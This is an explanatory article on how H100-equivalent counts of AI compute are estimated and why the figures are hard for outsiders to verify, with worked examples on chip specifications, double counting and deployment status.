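# How reliable are H100-equivalent GPU counts and other AI compute figures that outsiders cannot check?

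## What an H100-equivalent count is and why outsiders cannot check it

An H100-equivalent count expresses the AI computing capacity of a company, a country or the whole world as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Analysts, journalists and officials share these counts in tables. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts Google's holding at 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

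Almost 4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents in that row come from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, which Epoch AI converted using their specifications. The figure is an estimate because Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. For the TPUs alone, Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The total covers chips that Google owns, including some that other companies rent. It describes the end of 2025, and the world's capacity has grown a great deal since.

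### The chips and their owners

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI models' arithmetic, most of which can run in parallel. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are other well-known AI chips. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the most advanced AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

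*AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database of shipments, uses Nvidia's H100 as its unit of computing power because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people find a number of chips easier to grasp than a total of operations per second. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the chip brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

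One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100 chip at peak speed, meaning the maximum operations per second listed in its specification. Newer chips count for more than one. Google's TPUv7, for example, has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The count compares only specified speeds, and the chips' relative speeds in actual use can differ.

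Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies, the largest data-center owners, are known as hyperscalers.

### From the designer to the developer

A chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each of them publishes something different.

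Among chip designers, Nvidia publishes the most. It reports its data-center revenue and, within that, its revenue from computing hardware, which Epoch AI lists at $102.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia has also disclosed total shipments of its two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell, but it does not consistently break down its sales by chip. AMD reports a single data-center figure that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors, though it said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

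Google's TPUs are harder for outsiders to count. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into physical chips and places the manufacturing orders. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) therefore starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, which includes networking products, and its managers have said that custom AI chips make up roughly 65 to 70% of it. Google's share of that portion and the price it pays per chip still have to be estimated.

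Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips and combines them with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Outsiders know about this stage mainly from analysts' estimates of how TSMC divides its capacity among customers. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used one such estimate to project that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year.

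The finished chips then go to a server maker and become harder to track. Vendors such as Nvidia record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that this customer can be the firm assembling the servers. A sale can therefore appear in Nvidia's accounts before the chip reaches the company that will run it. Installing the hardware in a data center takes further weeks or months.

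The eventual owner is usually a cloud company, which publishes its capital spending but seldom its number of chips. Amazon has disclosed more than most, claiming 1 million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates who owns the rest by combining vendors' disclosures, capital spending, press reports of large purchases and its own study of big data centers.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the end of the chain and rent most of the compute they use. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It disclosed that capacity as electric power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into a chip count requires assumptions about which chips are drawing the power. Epoch AI estimated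 OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of about 1.25 to 2.19 million.

### Who produces the counts and who uses them

Because companies disclose so little, most counts come from third parties. Market-research firms such as Omdia and SemiAnalysis, and financial firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, produce many of them but publish only part of their work. SemiAnalysis, for instance, has published estimates of how fast Trainium volumes grew but keeps the absolute numbers private.

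Public estimates of the same quantity can differ widely. For Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, You et al. collected a projection of about 805,000 from SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, in which case the three estimates do not measure the same quantity.

Epoch AI builds on the public portion of this research and cautions that its figures are no substitute for proprietary ones. The edition of the State of AI Compute Index introduced in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) runs to 1 July 2026 and charts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator, divided into deployed, installing and announced. It counts physical GPUs from one vendor, so a company's number there will not match its number in H100e. Individuals produce tables too, including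 widely read blog posts that estimate a figure for each large company, such as *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* on the forum LessWrong.

Forecasters often use the results. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project AI 2027 frequently measures compute in H100e, and counts only chips above a performance threshold, which it describes as at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. Newsletters also report the numbers to business readers. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) put the capacity of the major technology companies at 21.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI advises against using its ownership figures for financial analysis, partly because joint ventures and outside investors own some of the hardware it credits to a single company.

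These numbers may matter most for export-control policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and judging whether the restrictions work requires some idea of how many chips get through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a more than fivefold range. Outsiders also don't know whether the government has a reliable estimate of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses Epoch AI's unit, expresses the hope that Washington "secretly maintains a credible estimate".

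### The world total

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, if Google's 5 million was roughly a quarter of the total. The stock had tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). An earlier release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave the figure many news readers saw, "more than 15 million", in January 2026. A reader who sees the two figures without their dates could easily think they conflict.

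Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. This figure counts physical chips regardless of strength, but it happens to be close to the total in H100e because weaker and stronger chips roughly balance out. The match does not hold for individual companies. Nvidia, for example, accounted for about half of the chips but over 66% of the capacity.

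The 20 million figure is already well out of date. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In its third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, worth 2 million H100e by the estimate in Somala and You (2026), *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of total capacity at 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026. At that pace the world would finish 2026 with about 50 million H100e, though this is an extrapolation rather than a count.

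Estimates of China's share depend heavily on what the count covers. In April 2026, Epoch AI put the share at just over 5%, counting chips that Chinese companies own but leaving out smuggled ones. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave about 10%, counting chips that ended up in China. Epoch AI worked out the November figure from customs records and domestic production.

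### Why checking is hard

Companies treat their chip counts as commercial secrets. A supplier who knew a buyer's exact stock could bargain harder, and a rival could judge how large a model the company could train. Auditors check the revenue that listed companies report, but an analyst who estimates chip counts from revenue has to assume prices and a mix of products. Only the company's own records could show whether those assumptions are right.

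Outsiders can observe data centers more easily than company records, and Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. As of early 2026, the sites it tracked held a minority of the world's estimated stock of AI compute. Satellite images also don't show which chips are inside a building.

Compute figures also depend on whether they count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, while its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million by Epoch AI's median estimate, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products, in proportions that Google does not publish. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, virtually all of it owned by cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A table of owners and a table of users can therefore rank the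 same companies differently, and anyone who adds the two together will count many chips twice. For example, the data center Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, so its chips could properly appear in either company's row.

Developers often don't disclose even the make of chip they used. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the training hardware, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They used a language model to decide cases where the signs were weak. For more than 40% of the models, they could not recover any sign of the chips used. They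 identified Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

Some of the 40% may have disclosed their hardware somewhere the software did not look, since a few announcements exist only in Chinese and the survey did not track every chip maker. Still, identifying the hardware behind an individual model is far easier than counting a company's chips, and for a large share of models public sources did not identify it. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of them, and Ríos and colleagues point out that the share whose developers reported it directly must be lower. Public reports link both Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model.

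How far a reader can trust a count depends first on how anyone came to know it. There are four kinds:

- A verified figure is a count that someone independent of the company has checked against records or hardware.
- A disclosed figure is a count that the company itself has stated and nobody independent has checked.
- An estimated figure is a count of existing chips that someone has inferred from other evidence, such as revenue, prices or electric power.
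- A projected figure is a count for a future date, whether a plan, a target or a forecast.

Amazon's figure of 1 million Trainium2 chips was disclosed, while Google's 5 million H100e and OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are estimates. OpenAI's count is an estimate even though it is based on a gigawatt figure that came from OpenAI.

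## Turning different chips into one unit

To express a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, an analyst takes each type of chip, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed relative to an H100, and adds up the results:

H100e = Σ nᵢ × (sᵢ ÷ s₀)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, sᵢ is the peak speed of one such chip, and s₀ is the peak speed of an H100 measured the same way. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200s and 200,000 of Amazon's Trainium2s. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100e and a Trainium2 at about 0.656. The fleet comes to 100,000 + 126,500 + 131,200, or about 358,000 H100e.

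The arithmetic is simple, but it requires knowing the speed of each type of chip and how many there are, and both are easier to get wrong than they look.

### Three yardsticks for speed

A chip has several peak speeds because it can work with numbers in several formats. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one but takes twice the space, and most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

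Epoch AI currently divides each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. In 2024 it compared chips at 16 bits, dividing by 989 trillion. The AI 2027 forecast uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, which AI 2027 rounds to about 15,800.

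All three measures give the same count for a chip that is exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. They give different counts for chips without an 8-bit mode, most of which are old. A chip with the H100's 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would count as one H100e by the 16-bit measure or by TPP, but as half an H100e by Epoch AI's current method.

Newer number formats raise a similar problem. Nvidia's recent chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and a comparison based on 8-bit performance doesn't count this ability. The choice of format can affect policy estimates. IFP, a US think tank, calculated that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would shrink America's advantage in AI compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The figure depends partly on how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers and partly on Chinese demand.

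Specification sheets can cause a more basic error. Nvidia lists the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures are twice the ones above because they assume sparsity, a technique in which half of a model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Speeds quoted without sparsity are called dense, and Epoch AI uses dense speeds throughout. So 1,979 trillion is both the chip's dense 8-bit speed and its sparse 16-bit speed. An analyst who compares one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed will be off by a factor of two.

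### A worked example

Cambricon is a Chinese chip designer whose main AI chip is the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold 110,232 of these chips in 2025. It has also collected the public claims about the chip's speed. A press article gives 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Other reports and a photographed slide, supposedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, give 345 trillion at 16 bits. Bernstein put the chip's TPP at 4,493.

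| Yardstick | Siyuan 590 | H100 | H100e per chip | H100e for 110,232 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | 512 | 1,979 | 0.26 | about 28,500 |
| Total processing performance | 4,493 | 15,800 | 0.28 | about 31,300 |
| 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | 345 | 989 | 0.35 | about 38,500 |

The highest result is 35% above the lowest, with no change in the number of chips. This is mainly because the published specifications are inconsistent, not because the yardsticks differ. A chip that performs 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would normally perform about 690 trillion at 8 bits, but the published 8-bit figure is 512 trillion, and Bernstein's TPP implies about 562 trillion. Unless the chip has an unusual design, at least two of the three specifications are wrong.

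It is unclear from the sources whether the Siyuan 590 is faster than the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100. It would have 82% of the A100's speed at 8 bits but be about 11% faster at 16 bits. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure and considers the result less certain than its conversions for well-documented chips.

Someone who mistakenly divided the 16-bit speed by 1,979 would get 0.17 H100e per chip and a total of about 19,200, half the correct 16-bit result. A reader who saw only the finished table would see nothing odd about that total.

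Huawei's chips have the same problem on a larger scale. Sources usually quote the Ascend 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but figures for its variants range from 280 to 400 trillion. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI carries these ranges through its calculation and reports an interval, which seems the right way to treat an uncertain specification.

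A difference of 10,000 H100e is negligible in the world total of about 20 million, but it is about a third of Cambricon's entry in a table that compares Chinese chip designers.

### Dies, packages and superchips

Chip counts can also be wrong, because "one GPU" doesn't always mean the same thing. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a chart showing 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China. Each Blackwell package, the finished chip that a customer installs, contains two dies, or pieces of silicon. Nvidia noted in small print on the slide that it was counting two GPUs per package. Epoch AI therefore reads the figure as 3 million packages.

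Huang gave a figure of 4 million for the previous generation, Hopper, which has one die per package. The chart showed that Blackwell had already sold 6 million, but it counted dies, and each Blackwell package has two. Counted in packages, Blackwell had sold 3 million, 1 million fewer than Hopper.

The mistake becomes serious when the count is converted to H100e. Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 H100e applies to a whole GB200 package. If all the Blackwells had that speed, 3 million packages would be worth about 7.6 million H100e. Multiplying 6 million dies by the same ratio gives 15.2 million, about three quarters of the world's stock at the end of that year. Counting dies also works if each one is converted at the speed of a single die, about 1.27 H100e.

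The name GB200 is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a "superchip" that joins two Blackwell packages to a CPU, while analysts also use it for each of the two packages. The most common Blackwell rack, the NVL72, contains 36 superchips, 72 packages and 144 dies. A table could therefore list the same rack as 36, 72 or 144 units, though its capacity would still be about 182 H100e.

### What peak speed leaves out

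Even with correct inputs, the formula compares chips only on how fast they can do arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch the data it works on, and for many tasks this is the slower step.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory and does about two operations with each weight. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. With 8-bit weights, which take up one byte each, the chip can read 3.35 trillion weights and do 1,979 trillion operations per second. That is about 590 operations for each weight it reads, compared with the two used for a single user's request.

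Operators deal with this by serving many users together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. By this rough arithmetic, an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous users to reach its peak speed. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, so memory size limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

Arithmetic speed, by contrast, usually limits training, because the chip processes large amounts of text at once and uses each weight many times each time it reads it from memory. Epoch AI says that its conversions are approximate and most accurate for training. The AI 2027 forecast calls TPP a strong proxy for inference (running a trained model) as well, but uses memory bandwidth to calculate how many AI research agents a company could run.

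Nvidia's H20 is probably the clearest case of a chip that the formula undervalues for inference. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market under US export controls, which limited TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reported 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 96 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The speed is for dense operations, since 296 × 8 gives 2,368, the TPP that Bernstein reported for the chip. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e, though its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

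The table below compares the H20 with three other chips, including AMD's MI300X. All values are relative to an H100 and are based on the dense 16-bit speeds and memory specifications in the reference page *Hardware Assumptions and Units*.

| Chip | Peak speed | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
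| MI300X | 1.32 | 2.40 | 1.58 |

Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. Those chips amount to 150,000 H100e by peak speed but 1.19 million by memory bandwidth, about eight times as many. They also fall below AI 2027's performance threshold, a TPP of 4,000, so they would not count in that forecast.

Prices suggest that buyers valued more than peak speed. The H20 sold for $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024, around half the price of an H100, so its buyers paid roughly three times as much for each unit of peak speed. This is weak evidence, because Chinese companies couldn't legally buy anything better from Nvidia and may have paid extra for that reason. Still, the price difference is a problem for any estimate that converts revenue into H100e by assuming that price is proportional to speed. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate relied on that assumption and named the H20 as an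 exception.

The H200 shows the same gap without the complication of export controls. It counts as exactly one H100e because Nvidia improved only the memory over the H100. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* describes it as materially faster than the H100 at producing tokens when memory limits speed, at a similar hourly rental price.

### Networks, software and the share of peak

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so chips spend some of their time exchanging data. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) argues that this communication often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works at Panmnesia, which develops interconnect technology and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the H800 is a separate example. Nvidia made it for China under export controls by slowing the H100's links to other chips without changing its peak speed. An H800 therefore counts as a full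 H100e even though it exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2025), argued that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's design choices made sense only for a company restricted to H800s. DeepSeek had adapted both its model and its infrastructure to the H800's slower links between chips. Because engineers could reduce the performance lost to slower links, a fixed discount on the H800 would not have captured their effect.

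Epoch AI now has a separate measure for inference, which compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), this measure gives Nvidia's GB300 in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of the B300 in an eight-GPU server. Both chips use the same generation of silicon, and the rack version's peak speed is only about 10% higher. Most of the difference in capacity comes from how many GPUs share a fast connection.

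Software can matter as much as hardware. In November 2026, the company doubleAI used its optimization system, Maxwell, to speed up a DeepSeek model on Nvidia B200s. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on the same chips. This is a vendor's result for one model, but the gain is larger than the 2.5-fold gap in 8-bit speed between an H100 and a GB300, and it would not change the chips' H100-equivalent count.

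No chip reaches its peak speed for long. AI 2027 assumes that training runs at 40% of peak. If the shortfall is the same for every chip, it cancels out of the ratio and doesn't distort H100e. But if one company's chips reach 40% of peak and another's reach 20%, the second company gets half as much work from each H100e. Outsiders seldom know these percentages for a company's whole fleet, so they usually can't correct for the difference.

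### How far measured performance departs from the unit

Some recent benchmarks run AI agents that write code, use tools and return repeatedly to a growing conversation. This work depends heavily on memory and networking. In June 2026 the AA-AgentPerf benchmark measured how many agents each system could support at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. The GB300 supported 41 times as many agents per GPU, though its peak speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

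Another benchmark, SemiAnalysis' AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions. Nvidia says the GB300 delivered up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. The slightly older GB200 has only about 1.8 times the H100 generation's peak speed per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's power figures.

The difference between 15 and 80 is probably due largely to memory. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so the model can't fit in one such server. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and could fit at 4 bits. Because the inference ratio between these two chips changes with the model, an analyst can't use a single ratio in the formula.

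These benchmarks favour the newest systems, and Nvidia chose which "up to" figures to publish. They also don't isolate the chip. SemiAnalysis points out that caching and transfers between servers also affect the result when a benchmark replays agent sessions. Even a large discount for all this would leave a gap far wider than 2.5 times. Nexithon Technologies reports that Epoch AI's index, which models performance instead of measuring it, puts the GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for agent work.

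The gap is much smaller in training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's results for its newest platform, Vera Rubin, on the industry benchmark MLPerf. The gain was up to 2 times in training and more than 10 times per watt in serving agents. H100e therefore seems a reasonable guide to how much training a fleet could do, but a poor one to how many agents it could run.

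### Whether to use the unit or list the chips

The main advantage of H100e is that it lets analysts add up different chips. Google has several generations of TPUs, and some are many times faster than others, so the number of TPUs is a poor measure of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

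The unit is also stable, because a chip's peak speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. Anyone with the specification can repeat the conversion. If analysts instead rated chips by measured inference performance, a software release like doubleAI's could triple a fleet's rating without anyone installing a chip. That would be a serious drawback for questions such as how fast the world is adding hardware.

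But a stable unit can still measure the wrong quantity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Anyone who estimated the growth in agent capacity from H100e would have underestimated it by almost half. When Bogaart and colleagues announced the index, they wrote that gains in inference can be much larger than raw speed suggests. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. A Chinese fleet with many H20s looks small in H100e but may be able to serve many users.

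Replacing peak speed with another single measure would still misrank some chips. Memory bandwidth would rank the H20 more sensibly for inference, but analysts usually measure the bandwidth of separate memory chips, which some designs lack. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chips, which keep their memory on the same silicon as the processor. They would score zero on that measure, despite moving data at 150 trillion bytes per second.

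A list of chips by type avoids choosing a measure in advance. Readers can convert it using peak speeds if they care about training, or using bandwidth or Li's index if they care about inference. They can also spot errors more easily in an entry such as "6 million Blackwell GPUs" than in a figure of 15.2 million H100e.

The drawback is that outsiders often know the total better than the mix. An analyst who knows how much a company spent on chips, but not which ones it bought, can still estimate its H100e fairly well if price roughly follows speed. Splitting that estimate by chip type requires more guesses, and the resulting list can look more exact than the evidence supports.

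For most purposes, it is sensible to publish the number of chips of each type, with a range where the mix is uncertain, alongside the H100e total and the measure used to convert them. An H100e total alone is adequate for tracking the growth of the world's hardware or comparing companies that use similar chips. It is much less adequate for comparing Google's TPUs with Microsoft's Nvidia GPUs, especially if the question is how many users each could serve. Epoch AI's ownership data already records holdings by chip model, which lets readers undo the conversion in a way they couldn't from the total alone.

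## Which chips are counted, and how the figure is known

To interpret a chip count, a reader needs to know what state the chips are in and how the number was obtained. These are separate questions, since a company can give an exact count of chips that are still in boxes, and an outsider can make a rough guess at chips that have been running for a year. Tables of H100-equivalents often omit both pieces of information, though the state of the chips alone can change the figure for a single site by a factor of three.

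### From announcement to operation

On its way into use, an AI chip can be in any of five states:

- Announced: someone has stated a plan to use the chips, but may have no contract for them.
- Ordered: a buyer has signed a contract with a supplier.
- Delivered: the chips have reached a buyer, which may be a server maker, or have arrived at the owner's warehouse or data center.
- Installed: the chips are in racks at the data center, but do not yet do any work for users.
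- Running: the chips are working for their owner or its customers.

Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs between June and August to the large data center in Abilene, Texas, that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The target for the site is 450,000. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists both figures and labels the 131,000 as "installing" because delivered chips may not be in operation yet.

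A table could therefore cite a respectable source for either Abilene number, though neither is the number of chips running. The 131,000 excludes any chips Oracle delivered before June, so the site may well have had more than that by the end of August, though some may not have been working yet.

Oracle's word "delivered" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Oracle had delivered the 131,000 GPUs to OpenAI ready for use, so that they were practically running. Oracle used the word this way when it described six of the site's eight buildings as "delivered to the customer". But it could also mean that Nvidia had delivered the chips to Oracle, in which case they could have been months away from running. Oracle also did not name the chip. If all the GPUs were GB200s, the delivery would come to about 331,000 H100e and the target to about 1.14 million.

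News reports sometimes describe chips as further along than the evidence supports, for example as bought when they are only planned. On August 26, 2026, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that AWS planned to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs during 2027 and 2028, as the finance site Insider Monkey reported in *AWS Plans 2 Million More NVIDIA GPUs*. Four days later, TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* also carried a headline in which Amazon "is buying" them. A second Insider Monkey article, *Amazon Triples Its NVIDIA GPU Orders to 3 Million Chips*, apparently added the plan to an earlier commitment of more than one million and described the total as orders.

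Chips that are planned or on order may also never be installed. The Indian cloud company Yotta had 8,192 H100s in operation and another 10,240 newer GPUs on order, according to a November 2025 prospectus. Its parent company withdrew its share registration two months later, and State of AI Report has no confirmation that Yotta installed any of the newer chips. In Malaysia, the press reported that a company called Aolani planned to install 36,000 GB200s. Aolani later said that 22,000 new GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to just over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 existing GPUs, too few to include the 36,000 in the reported plan.

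Even delivered chips may sit unused because there is nowhere to install them. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", and that he had no "warm shells" (finished buildings with power and cooling) to plug them into. *What if we run out of capacity* quotes him at length. Linington (2025), in *The GPU war is over*, explains that Nadella was describing a shortage of powered buildings close to the grid, after the industry had spent two years worrying about a shortage of chips.

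Nadella gave no number. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had trouble finding places for its chips, but it cannot support an estimate of how many were idle or for how long. Linington's introduction drops the "may" and states that Microsoft has chips it can't plug in.

Worldwide, the difference between delivered and running chips is large because sales were growing so fast. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

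There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware it received. By late 2025 that had fallen to weeks. The full delay can be longer because a seller may record the sale while a server maker still has the chips.

Rows in the same table can also differ in whether they count delivered or running chips. Epoch AI bases most of its ownership figures on sellers' revenue, so Google's 5 million H100e are delivered chips. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, about 4 million H100e would have been running. For xAI, Epoch AI used the operating capacity of xAI's data centers, so that figure is much closer to a count of running chips. Comparing the two rows directly therefore somewhat overstates Google's lead in running chips.

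### Owned and rented chips

Anyone counting chips also has to decide whether to assign each one to its owner or its user. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

Adding a table of users to a table of owners can therefore count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's median estimates of use by five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, including 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Nearly all of these are already included in the owners' table's total of 20 million, so adding the two figures would give 26 million, which is about 30% too high.

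The overlap is harder to remove from a table that mixes a few owners with a few users. Suppose it lists Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind presumably uses Google's own chips, so its whole row is already counted in Google's. Anthropic rents from both Google and Amazon, and neither side publishes how many chips come from each, so an outsider can't tell how much of Anthropic's 1.19 million to subtract. If the table listed OpenAI instead of Anthropic, the overlap with Google would be much smaller, because OpenAI rents mostly from other companies.

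Sometimes more than two companies could reasonably count the same chips. At Abilene, Crusoe built the site and is the landlord, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. All three could announce the same 131,000 GPUs. In Portugal, the cloud company Nscale has more than 12,600 GB300s at a site whose capacity goes to Microsoft. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from smaller clouds, so its customers may count those chips too.

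It also isn't always clear which company is using a chip. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs them on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them would raise the total by around 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e, and by 50% at most. There is a case for including them because OpenAI gets a share of the revenue, but the result would not be comparable with a figure for Anthropic that leaves out the same kind of use.

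Counts by owner are more reliable for a world total, because most chips have one owner but may have several users over a year. However, they are a poor guide to which developer can train the largest model. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but Meta also needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

### Are $200 billion of GPUs sitting in warehouses?

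If many delivered chips are not running, tables based on sales overstate the computing power companies can use. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, made an extreme version of the claim that chips are sitting unused in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (September 2026). He argued that more than $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses, and that nearly all of Nvidia's revenue growth comes from speculative purchases by cloud companies that take years to install what they buy.

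A lot depends on whether Zitron is right. In an earlier article, *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, he priced a rack of 72 GPUs at $3 million. At that price, $200 billion would buy about 4.8 million GPUs. If they were GB200s, they would equal roughly 12 million H100e, more than half the world's stock at the end of 2025.

Zitron starts from the premise that companies are finishing few of the data centers they announce. He had written that only 33% of announced US data centers were under construction, and that most of the Microsoft projects he could find had barely started. In *Where are all the data centers* he complained, with some justification, that there is very little reliable information about unfinished sites.

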